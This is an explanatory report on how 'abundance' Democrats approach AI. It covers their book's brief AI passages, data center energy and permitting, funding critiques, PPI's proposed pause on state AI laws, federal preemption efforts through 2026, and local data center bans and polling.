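# How "abundance" Democrats approach AI, data centers and regulation

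## Who the abundance Democrats are and what their book says about AI

"Abundance Democrats" is a loose name for the politicians, writers and advocacy groups in and around the US Democratic Party who want to increase the supply of housing, energy, infrastructure and new inventions. They think that rules and procedures, often ones that Democrats wrote, have made these too slow and costly to build, and that government has lost much of its ability to carry out its plans. The journalist Derek Thompson coined the phrase "abundance agenda" in 2022. *Abundance* (2025), which he wrote with the New York Times columnist and podcast host Ezra Klein, brought the program to a wide audience.

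Artificial intelligence was a minor topic in that book. It matters more now because AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are warehouse-sized buildings full of computers, and data centers need land, power plants and transmission lines. A program for building things faster therefore affects AI whether or not its supporters care about the technology, and they have no common position on it.

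They also don't all like the label. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York and one of the movement's best-known supporters, told a 2025 conference that he never uses the word "abundance" in the South Bronx, according to Weigel's *The A-word* (2025). Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, does use it. In June 2025, when he signed a law loosening environmental rules for new housing, he wrote that the state was embracing "an abundance agenda", according to Axios' *"Abundance" movement sparks Dems' identity fight for 2028*. Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist mayor of New York, has borrowed parts of the program and pairs them with a rent freeze.

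Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, classifies the versions of abundance in an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He treats abundance as a set of problems and tools that people with different ideologies can adopt. Klein and Thompson, whose version he calls "Liberal Abundance", accept markets but want an ambitious government. Supporters of a "moderate-abundance synthesis" combine the supply program with cultural moderation inside the Democratic Party and worry less about corporate power than the left does. He also identifies a "Dark Abundance" on the right. These distinctions matter because some of the people critics cite as evidence about the movement are not Democrats.

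### How the book explains scarcity

Klein and Thompson argue that Americans live with "chosen scarcities". They write that for decades Democrats used housing vouchers, insurance subsidies and tuition grants to help people pay for things, but gave little thought to the supply of housing or medical care. When supply cannot grow, the extra money pushes prices up. The median American home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and 6 times in 2020.

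They trace the stuck supply to laws passed in response to the postwar building boom. After the Second World War, the country built fast and did a good deal of damage, running highways through poor neighborhoods and polluting rivers and air. In the 1960s and 1970s, lawmakers responded with environmental statutes and new rights to object and sue. Thompson credits those laws with cleaning the air and water. But in an interview with DiResta, Frazier and colleagues (2025), *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order*, he said they also moved liberals from "a politics of building to a politics of blocking".

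One of those statutes, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), comes up often in arguments about energy. It requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve or fund it. An agency may still approve or fund a harmful project once it has studied the harm properly. But opponents can sue, arguing that the study left something out, and a judge can order the agency to redo it. "Permitting" usually refers to all the federal, state and local approvals, reviews and lawsuits that a project must get through before anyone builds it. A "veto point" is any step in that process at which an opponent can stop or delay the project.

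Marc Dunkelman, whose book *Why Nothing Works* covers similar ground, gave an example on The Ezra Klein Show's *What We Got Right — and Wrong — in 'Abundance'* (2026). In 2016, a developer proposed a power line through the Maine woods to bring in Canadian hydropower, which by Dunkelman's account would save as much carbon as taking about 700,000 cars off the road. Construction took until 2026 because people who valued the forest used the legal means available to them, and the delay didn't require any corporation to hoard anything.

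The other half of the diagnosis, alongside lawsuits, is what Klein calls "everything-bagel liberalism", the habit of loading a public program with so many worthy side goals that it fails at its main one. Thompson's example is the Biden administration's $42 billion program for rural broadband. He told DiResta and colleagues about an official in a southern state whose applications went back and forth to Washington for three years over workforce plans and pricing promises, without producing a single connection. This example is weaker than it looks, because large telecom companies also slowed the program by contesting its affordability requirements, its maps and rival bids, according to Brown Political Review's *Build, Baby, Build*. If both accounts are true, the diagnosis should include corporate power as well as procedure.

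Unlike libertarians, Klein and Thompson want government to choose goals and then remove the obstacles to them. Their model is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program in which federal officials paid several companies to develop COVID vaccines simultaneously, arranged for the special glass vials, bought the doses and gave them away. Thompson calls this role "bottleneck detective". A year after the book was published, he said on The Ezra Klein Show that politicians had taken up the vocabulary and passed laws, but housing starts in California had not risen. He and Klein also accepted that they had written too little about how builders finance housing when interest rates are high.

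### What Klein and Thompson say about AI

The book opens in an imagined 2050, in a house with solar panels on the roof and desalinated water in the tap. About two pages in, Klein and Thompson write that AI, together with "labor rights, and economic reforms", has reduced poverty and let most people finish in a few days what used to take them five, without earning less. They write that AI's "profits are shared" because it rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity".

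That claim is more about distribution than about machines, and the book is vague about how the distribution would work. On The Ezra Klein Show in 2026, Thompson admitted that the book has no worked-out AI policy, then interpreted the scene more specifically than the text does. He said government should tax the profits of AI companies, which may become some of the most profitable in history, and give the money to the public. He also said it should shape labor policy so that higher productivity leads to a shorter workweek for everyone instead of unemployment for a fifth of the workforce, but he did not explain how. Dunkelman, who was also on the show, doubted the shorter week would happen, since Americans have mostly used the time saved by new technology to do more work.

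Other mentions of AI in the introduction and first chapter are brief. Klein and Thompson hope for AI that adapts to children who learn differently, and they cite the crowding of AI companies into a few miles of the Bay Area as proof that cities still matter. Discussing a leftist book that puts AI and gene editing at the center of a post-work society, they warn that such technologies could become "accelerators of inequality and despair" without just policies and institutions. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, the fullest attack on the movement's ties to the industry, overstates AI's role by describing shared AI wealth as what makes the whole imagined future possible. Cheap clean energy accounts for most of the improvements in that scene, and AI appears there only alongside labor rights and reform.

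Klein has since said that he and Thompson considered covering AI in the book but mostly cut it because the field "was moving too fast".

They did mean to change how liberals feel about technology in general. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks corporate influence on government, has collected Klein's statements on this from half a dozen podcasts. He told the host Scott Galloway that one aim of the book was to repair a "dysfunctional relationship" between liberals and technology. He says that after 2016, liberals came to see the technology industry as a handful of billionaires spreading disinformation, and that their anger at the companies made them lose interest in what technology could do. He thinks this is a mistake because many progressive goals, especially decarbonization, depend on inventions.

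By April 2026 he thought a progressive politics of technology was further away than at the start of 2025, and he called much of the anger at AI companies merited. He noted that AI executives now promise "abundance" too, while ordinary people hear that jobs are about to become scarce. On the same program, Thompson proposed that Americans copy the Amish a little by asking whether a technology fits their values before adopting it. He would not ban AI, but he disliked reports of landowners selling data center developers sites that could have been used for housing.

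The book's most practical idea about AI concerns electricity. On a podcast hosted by Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large Democratic donor, Thompson said that he and Klein hoped AI's energy demands would be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy", as quoted by the Revolving Door Project. Their reasoning seems to be that wind and solar developers have wanted faster approvals for years but lacked the political weight to get them, whereas AI companies need power soon and politicians of both parties listen to them. If Congress speeds up permitting for AI companies, the same process would also serve wind farms, solar farms and the lines that connect them to cities.

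That works only if demand lasts. Thompson was unsure it would through much of 2025, when he found it easy to argue that AI was a bubble because companies were spending more on chips, buildings and power than on any earlier private infrastructure project, and several smaller booms, including the railroads, had ended in crashes. In *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived*, Thompson (2026) reversed himself, writing that AI companies had run short of computing power, not customers. He now prefers to compare AI with electricity in the early twentieth century, when builders could not keep up with demand but still caused the country enormous financial and political trouble.

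There is less evidence that AI's demand for power will lead to cleaner energy. Jeff Hauser, who directs the Revolving Door Project, says in *Can the abundance movement save the Democrats?* (Bendavid, 2025) that energy companies back the movement because they want quick permits for natural gas pipelines, and that AI's demand for power gives them the opportunity. The New Republic reports that gas supplies more than three-quarters of the on-site power that data centers are now adding. The Institute for Progress, a think tank close to the movement, has published proposals for speeding up gas pipelines to data centers as well as transmission lines. A faster approval process speeds up any kind of project, so whether it cuts emissions depends on what legislators write into it and on what is cheapest to build. Congress reopened that question with the permitting law of December 2026.

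### PPI, the Center for New Liberalism and WelcomeFest

The book is associated with several centrist Democratic organizations, most of them older than it. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a center-left think tank in Washington, supplied ideas to Bill Clinton's "New Democrats". Will Marshall, its longtime president, helped found it in 1989. PPI's main contribution to the AI debate is its proposal to pause state AI laws. The Center for New Liberalism began as the Neoliberal Project, an online community that Jeremiah Johnson and Colin Mortimer built up, and later became a PPI program.

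WelcomeFest is a yearly conference in Washington that bills itself as the largest public gathering of centrist Democrats. WelcomePAC, a political action committee that Liam Kerr co-founded, runs it. The conference's 2025 sponsors included the think tank Third Way and the New Democrat Coalition, a House caucus with the same Clinton-era roots as PPI. *I Just Got Back From the Centrist Rally* (Chávez, 2025) describes the crowd treating *Abundance* as a holy text. That year's speakers included Thompson, Torres and Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts congressman who calls himself an "Abundist". The following year, Teles asked a panel for solutions as large as the country's problems and mostly heard the book's ideas about housing (The New Republic, 2026).

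Neither reporter described any speaker setting out a position on AI, but both were unfriendly observers focused on other subjects and may have left out relevant remarks. In 2025 Auchincloss did attack social media companies as the most "pernicious, nefarious corporations in modern history" and accused the left of doing their work for them, which suggests he is not an uncritical supporter of the technology industry. Third Way took a clearer position the next spring, outside the conference. Acharya and Portuondo (2026), in *Centrist group*, report a memo in which Third Way urged Democrats to embrace the growth of data centers while accounting for the power these buildings use.

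### The charge that the movement serves the AI industry

In *Why the “Abundance Agenda” Could Sink the Democratic Party*, Regunberg (2025), a critic on the party's left, does not object to zoning reform. But he thinks wealthy donors promote abundance to head off a populist turn against corporations, and he quotes Thompson describing the project as a way to channel anger at the establishment "toward our own ends". Critics on the left also have a narrower complaint about AI, which is that the donors include people who stand to profit from data centers and would want a program against veto points.

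The largest sum in the case is the $120 million that Open Philanthropy announced in March 2025 it would spend over three years through an Abundance and Growth Fund. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped launch Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The New Republic reports that half of the fund's money came from Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe. John Arnold's philanthropy is another regular funder. Arnold, a former energy trader, sits on Meta's board and advises the company on energy for its data centers. The charge fits Open Philanthropy less well than it fits Arnold, because Open Philanthropy has also been one of the largest funders of research into the dangers of AI.

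The Abundance 2025 conference, held in Washington that September, was a cross-party event, so its program is a poor guide to what abundance Democrats in particular think. Weigel found funders and guests there from the Koch network and a libertarian law firm, alongside liberals who mostly wanted to save the Democratic Party. By The New Republic's count, the schedule had as much on AI as on housing. The speakers included an Nvidia policy director and Dean Ball, who worked on President Trump's AI Action Plan. Two trade groups backed by technology companies were among the sponsors: the New American Industrial Alliance and Chamber of Progress, which is funded by Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others.

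Next American Era, a group that started in early 2026 to promote growth and deregulation, is closer to the party. Its head, Cheri Bustos, is a former Illinois congresswoman who once ran the House Democrats' campaign arm. After leaving Congress she became a lobbyist, and her clients included OpenAI and the software company Oracle. The New Republic reports that Oracle spent over $11 million on lobbying in 2025 and OpenAI just under $3 million, but these are the companies' totals, not what they paid Bustos. Neither that article nor the Revolving Door Project cites any AI proposal from Next American Era.

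The critics' best evidence may be what abundance groups have published under their own names. These publications show, without any need to trace donations, that the groups favor a large AI buildout. Inclusive Abundance, which acts as the movement's organizing arm, made AI one of five core policy areas in its survey of the field and left out public transit, which it promised to add in 2026. The Institute for Progress wants government to "radically reduce timelines for environmental permitting" so that companies can build data centers on the scale of several nuclear plants.

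One supporter, Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favors technological solutions, told the 2025 conference that abundance is "bottom-up" and that its members "found each other". The New Republic answers that a roomful of think tanks, philanthropists and investors is no grassroots movement, and it is right about what the word means. Trembath has a better point about timing, because housing activists in San Francisco were making the central argument by 2014, long before the fund existed or AI companies needed gigawatts of power. But Collison was also involved early, co-writing a 2019 essay that called for a science of progress, from which part of the movement descends.

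Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the conference from the stage, recalled that when he was asked for the abundance position on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." That position is coherent, since housing reform does not depend on any view of AI, but it is difficult to maintain at an event with an Nvidia speaker. A critical New Republic article acknowledges that nothing in abundance thought requires enthusiasm for AI, and that Thompson writes about AI's harms as well as its promise. In his April 2026 essay, he took seriously Anthropic's decision to withhold a model for fear of what hackers could do with it, and on The Ezra Klein Show he said that the political power AI fortunes will buy "scares me".

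If these ties are all as close as the critics say, they would help explain why the movement grew so fast and why AI got a chapter in a survey that left out buses. They would also be a reason to check the movement's claims about data centers more carefully than usual, but they could not show that the claims are false. Thompson says, for example, that rents in Austin fell after builders put up a great many homes there, and readers can check that by looking at rents. It is also hard to tell whether a donor changed a group's views or funded the group because it already held them, and the critics offer no case of an abundance Democrat who changed position after a grant.

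*Abundance* argues for a government that can decide quickly and act on its decisions, but Klein himself said in 2026 that the stronger government becomes, the more it matters who can buy influence over it. His example was a political committee, with money from AI investors and a co-founder of OpenAI, that was trying to defeat a congressional candidate who wanted to regulate the industry. If he could add a chapter to the book, it would probably be about campaign finance. Dunkelman objected that the country cannot put off building homes and power lines until it changes how it pays for elections.

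## The proposal to pause state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Overriding state or local law with a federal law on the same subject is called preemption. PPI opposed the budget bill but supported a shorter pause. In *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (2025), its analyst Andrew Fung asked Congress to pause state AI regulation for three years, in a separate bill, to give itself time to write national rules.

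Fung does not present the pause as part of the abundance agenda, but he too worries about well-meant rules piling up.

### The lesson Fung draws from privacy law

State legislators introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2024, and 26 states had passed AI laws by spring 2025, on subjects from health care to elections. Fung fears that conflicting rules will slow American developers while China moves ahead. Most of his evidence comes from data privacy, an older field in which Congress never passed a general law and 20 states wrote their own.

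The state privacy laws differ on how companies must get consent to use sensitive data, how people opt out, and whether individuals can sue. Fung says a company cannot comply everywhere by following the strictest law, because the laws differ in structure as well as strictness. He cites a 2022 estimate that compliance would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years if all 50 states passed such laws, including more than $200 billion for small businesses. But 30 states have not passed such a law, and Fung offers no comparable figure for AI.

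His political argument is stronger. When Congress considered a national privacy law in 2022, five states had comprehensive privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and Gavin Newsom worried that the bill would weaken California's protections, and it never reached a House vote. By the time Congress tried again in 2024, 18 states had laws, and that bill died in committee. Fung concludes that each new state law gives more members of Congress something to defend, so a national standard becomes harder to pass every year. He thought Congress still had time to avoid this problem with AI because no state had passed comprehensive AI regulation, though Colorado arguably had. Its 2024 AI Act requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

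During the pause, Congress was to write a framework covering transparency, competition and abusive uses of AI, and to settle questions such as legal liability and copyright. Fung rejects a ten-year pause because AI will create problems that nobody has foreseen, and people would have "no recourse" if Congress failed to act. He expects a three-year deadline to give lawmakers "a strong incentive". The deadline might not have that effect, because AI companies would be free of state rules during the pause. They would have little reason to accept federal rules until the pause was about to end, and could lobby for an extension instead.

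PPI also objected that Republicans were trying to pass the measure through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that lets the Senate act by simple majority. PPI thinks Congress should not use it for other kinds of policy and wanted the pause to go through "regular order", which in the Senate usually means getting 60 votes. In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that Republicans would then need seven Democratic senators and would have to offer them something in return. PPI's demand for regular order might therefore have done more to produce federal rules than its three-year limit.

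### How one California law would fare

Despite the word "targeted" in his title, Fung does not list any laws that the pause should block or spare, and he offers no draft text. The House provision was more specific. According to the text in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), it barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permitting and zoning for it, as long as they placed no special burdens on AI.

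California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) is a good test case because Fung criticizes the state's watermarking rules, repeating critics' complaints that invisible markers in AI-generated content are costly, error-prone and easy to get around. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) summarizes the law and concludes that the House text would likely void it. Haykel wrote the paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

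| What SB 942 does | House version, ten years | PPI's version, three years |
|---|---|---|
| Makes certain AI providers put visible and embedded labels on AI-generated images, video and audio | Unenforceable, because it is a design requirement aimed at AI | Probably unenforceable; Fung criticizes watermarking rules |
| Makes them offer the public a free tool for detecting such content | Unenforceable, because it is also a requirement aimed at AI | Probably unenforceable, though Fung does not discuss detection tools |
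| Sets civil penalties for companies that don't comply | Unenforceable, because the exception covers only criminal penalties | Probably unenforceable while the duties themselves are on hold |

The House provision would mostly have delayed enforcement in California. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* explains that the provision barred states from enforcing AI laws, not from passing them. California could have kept SB 942 on the books and enforced it once the pause ended, unless Congress had replaced it by then.

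The House text would have treated a law with criminal penalties differently. Virginia's HB 2124 makes it a crime to use deepfakes for fraud or defamation and lets the people depicted sue for damages. Haykel thinks the House text would have left the criminal penalties in place but might have blocked the lawsuits. Fung does not address the distinction between criminal penalties and lawsuits.

### Objections to a pause, and PPI's answers

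Critics mainly object that a pause without federal rules leaves people unprotected. The Brennan Center's *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI* (2025) points out that when Congress overrode state rules on aviation or medical devices, it put federal rules in their place. The House provision could have stopped states from enforcing more than 149 laws, with almost no federal rules to replace them.

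Bullock offers a partial counterexample from 1978, when Congress barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting federal regulation of them. But Congress left in place state laws on airport zoning, damaged luggage and much else, and by then governments had decades of experience with airplanes. He argues that the House provision was more like barring every state law about airplanes.

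PPI's answer is to limit the pause to three years, which would shorten the gap in protection. Fung proposes no federal protection during those years, so someone harmed by an AI system in the second year of his pause could have as little recourse as someone harmed in the ninth year of the House version.

Critics also say that states are useful testing grounds. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) reports that some House Democrats argued in committee that state laws could inform federal ones. Fung does not address this argument directly, but his history of privacy law implies a reply, that state experiments harden into positions that members of Congress then defend. The Brennan Center reads the same history the other way. It cites California's 2018 privacy law and Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data as proof that states can set standards "without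 derailing innovation", but does not measure the laws' effect on innovation.

Better evidence on how much existing AI laws burden developers doesn't support PPI's case. The Brennan Center reviewed laws passed since 2019 and found that most target people who misuse AI. *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the industry, calls the vast majority of the 1,000-plus state bills of 2025 harmless. Many set up study committees or punished people who distribute AI-generated child pornography. Fung's count of 700 bills is therefore weak evidence of that burden. Bullock agrees that the laws in force in 2025 were not a significant burden, but he thinks bad early rules can become hard to undo, which is a reason not to wait too long.

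History partly supports Fung on timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied how Congress handled earlier technologies and found that the best time for preemption seems to be after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. It also found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area, and that differences among state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption. A pause on a few kinds of law could fit that record, but Fung would have to say which kinds.

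The House text might also have stopped local limits on data centers. It did not mention data centers, but it defined an "AI system" to include any "hardware" or "utility" that operates even partly by using AI. In May 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures warned that this would undercut states' authority over the permitting, construction and operation of data centers. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* adds that the text's exception for laws that speed up zoning makes sense only if the provision covered buildings. It concludes that New Jersey could not have enforced its later law requiring special electricity rules for data centers.

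The group published that report during the 2026 campaign to embarrass Republicans who were running on local control. A court might also have decided that a data center is not an AI system. Still, the zoning exception is hard to explain if the drafters were thinking only of software. Fung's paper does not mention data centers, so it is unclear whether towns would have kept their zoning powers under PPI's pause.

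### From the Senate vote to December 2026

In a letter, 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators opposed the House provision. Senate Republicans tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money. Ted Cruz of Texas, its main backer in the Senate, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the pause to five years and exempt some state laws. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the deal collapsed during the final round of amendments. On July 1, 2025, a week after PPI released its paper, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

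Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to strike the provision. The Center for American Progress (2025) blames the defeat on vague drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit the provision into a budget bill. That explanation is consistent with PPI's complaint about procedure.

In November 2025, Republicans tried again to pause state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, but the effort failed. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) opposed it after a supermajority vote of its members, and Demand Progress' *Trump Keeps Trying to Disarm States so Big Tech Can Prey* describes a coalition of more than 250 organizations that also opposed it.

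In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling aides to develop a national policy for preempting state AI laws. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) pointed out that an executive order cannot erase those laws. But this one threatened states' broadband funding. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers' decision to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for identifying the state laws it considered "onerous".

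In March 2026, the White House published a four-page policy framework. According to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ Roll Call, the White House asked Congress for broad preemption of state AI laws, limits on AI companies' liability and faster permitting for data centers. It also proposed some protections related to children, copyright holders and energy costs, but no new regulator.

That June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that came closer to what Fung had asked for. Their Great American AI Act would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike PPI's pause, it included federal safety rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety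 of the most advanced models, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states urged Congress to reject preemption, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to accept independent audits and report safety incidents, and would set a single national standard on those subjects. Bullock had recommended a similar approach in 2025, arguing that Congress should preempt state laws only where it sets its own rules. Congress had not passed a national standard by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democratic midterm victories could bring one without ending the patchwork of state laws.

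PPI's later work on AI has addressed other questions. In October 2025, *New PPI Report Warns* (Goldberg and Hansen, 2025) advised states to have their attorneys general enforce AI laws and not to let private lawyers sue over violations. That advice assumes that states will keep regulating AI. Goldberg and Hansen also praise lawmakers in California and Colorado for seeking clarity, whereas Fung had used California to illustrate the jumble of state laws. In August 2026, PPI placed a fellow for AI policy, the former Google lawyer Astri Kimball Van Dyke, in the office of Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. *PPI Names Astri Kimball Van Dyke Senior Fellow for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (O'Keefe, 2026) quotes her as saying that "state legislatures aren't waiting for the federal government". Neither announcement repeats or withdraws the call for a pause.

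### Whether other abundance Democrats agree

Klein has worried publicly about AI's dangers for years. In a March 2023 New York Times column, he wrote that people must either adapt to AI faster or make an enforceable, collective decision to slow it down. His unease about AI money in elections suggests he would distrust a pause on state laws that the industry had lobbied for. He and Thompson both want more public control over AI, but someone who shares their views could still prefer that Congress regulate it rather than the states.

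The Center for New Liberalism is part of PPI, so its support for a pause would not be independent evidence of what the wider movement thinks. The reported WelcomeFest speeches did not address state AI laws. The Abundance Institute, which is not a Democratic organization, signed a January 2026 letter supporting temporary preemption. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group in the Koch network, published the letter.

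Elected Democrats who share the movement's goals are divided. Scott Peters, a California congressman who has worked for years on faster permitting, cosponsored the FRONTIER Act. In a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Peters praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". Newsom has also expressed concern about a patchwork, according to DLA Piper, but in 2025 he signed an AI safety law by state senator Scott Wiener, who has also written several of California's laws to speed up housing construction. When Trump issued his executive order, Wiener called it "ridiculous" and promised to fight in court any attempt to enforce it, PBS reported.

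PPI is therefore not alone in its impatience with 50 sets of AI rules. But the bill Peters supports would replace state rules with federal ones, while Fung's plan would pause state laws first and give Congress three years to decide what should replace them.

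## Data center bans and the abundance alternative

PPI wanted states to stop enforcing AI laws while Congress wrote national ones. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a bill that would instead impose a nationwide moratorium on data center construction until Congress regulated AI.

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly what 16,000 homes use, if they have very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so projects already under way would have to stop.

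To lift the ban, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, keep AI from displacing workers, and give the public a share of AI companies' wealth. Data centers built afterward could not raise consumers' power bills, worsen climate change, or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so a ban with these conditions could last a long time.

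The sponsors do want to slow AI down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes Ocasio-Cortez on rising electric bills, sexual deepfakes and immigration agents' use of AI for surveillance. To prevent a global race, the bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar laws. The export ban would not stop China from using chips it makes itself.

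Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). That week Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national moratorium.

### Bans in towns and states

By March 2026, more than 100 communities had adopted their own moratoriums, by Sanders's count. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks local bans are not enough. Its paper *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues that one data center can raise bills across a utility's whole territory, and that developers who meet resistance sometimes move to a neighboring district with weaker rules.

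Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban that spring, but the governor vetoed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Data center bans don't protect communities* (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium in July. In August, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026).

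On November 3, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) found that this side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centers in their area, its best result, and did almost as well in votes on specific projects. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn their council's rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Measures that only set up a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments, got much less support. The following week, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

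### What pollsters asked

In its first poll on the subject, conducted March 2–18, 2026, Gallup asked whether people favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% opposed it, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area.

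Gallup listed four answers, none of them neutral, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania let people say they neither supported nor opposed new data centers in their area. In Annenberg's survey, which also ended in March, 49% opposed them. When it asked again between June 16 and July 19, opposition had reached 61%, with 25% neutral and 14% in favor, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026). Politico asks about data centers within three miles of people's homes, and opposition rose from 28% in January to 50% in October, according to its *Poll* (2026). Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between pollsters, but not the rise that Annenberg and Politico each measured.

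These questions are about nearby data centers, so they don't show that 71% of Americans want Sanders's bill. Lundry reports that New Jersey voters polled by Stockton University split 40–40 on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town. In *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, Becker and Sagatelova (2026) found little support for a nationwide moratorium. But they work for Third Way, which opposes one, and they published in March, before much of the rise.

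Opposition to data centers seems to come more from worries about money than from worries about AI itself. In an October poll that OpenAI paid for, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main concern about data centers and 15% named harms from AI. Annenberg found that opposition to data centers jumped while views of AI barely changed, and that heavy users of AI objected to data centers about as often as people who never used it. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that companies can reduce support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay the related electricity costs and limit local environmental damage. Centrist Democrats propose requiring companies to do much the same.

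### The case for better deals

In *Cut Better Deals, But Don't Shutter Data Centers*, PPI's Will Marshall (2026) urges communities to stop offering sales tax breaks and to negotiate agreements that require developers to disclose the resources they need, reduce noise and help train local workers. He admits that an average data center may employ only about 200 people. He also wants more natural gas and nuclear power alongside renewables, a position many climate groups oppose.

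The Seattle Times opinion article *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) argues that cities can already address the harms of data centers, using electricity rates for costs, water standards for water use, and zoning and noise rules for the site. A city can also study the effects without halting applications. This is a good argument against a ban where officials use those tools, but many residents want a ban because they doubt that officials will.

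In Third Way's memo *Electricity Affordability in the Age of AI* (2026), Hsie and Whittaker call a moratorium "understandable, but misguided". They point out that inflation, an aging grid and wildfires are also raising electric bills, and that a ban would fix none of these. Emily Becker of Third Way told Acharya and Portuondo in April that this was "a real mushy moment where public opinion can be shaped". Opinion moved sharply against data centers over the next few months.

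Noah Smith, an economics blogger sympathetic to the abundance agenda, worries that widespread data center bans could cause a recession. In Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he argues that data center construction is the main thing keeping the economy growing, so such bans would put many people out of work and shrink their retirement savings. He thinks a ban in New York alone wouldn't matter much, because companies could build in Texas, but he became alarmed when Texas froze approvals too.

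But Noah Smith, who opposes banning data centers now, favors limits in the long run. He expects people to keep finding paid work even if AI can do everything, because computing power will be scarce and its owners will save it for the most valuable tasks. But people and data centers both need energy, and AI's owners might someday bid up energy prices so high that ordinary people can't afford fuel or food. Reserving some energy for people would prevent that. This is a more radical argument for limits than most local opponents of data centers make.

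Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, thinks most of the case against data centers is exaggerated. He says the country has plenty of water for them, good policy can keep them from raising electricity prices, and their taxes benefit towns. Marshall takes the water problem more seriously, especially in the desert West.

Yglesias concedes that data centers raise carbon emissions, and that the worst heat will fall on poor tropical countries that may get little of AI's wealth. He proposes a carbon tax on data centers alone. He reasons that voters dislike carbon taxes because they don't want to pay them, but might gladly tax an industry they dislike. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, Yglesias (2026) also says he abandoned an article because he could not find out how many data centers companies had built in 2025.

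### How a large-load rate class works

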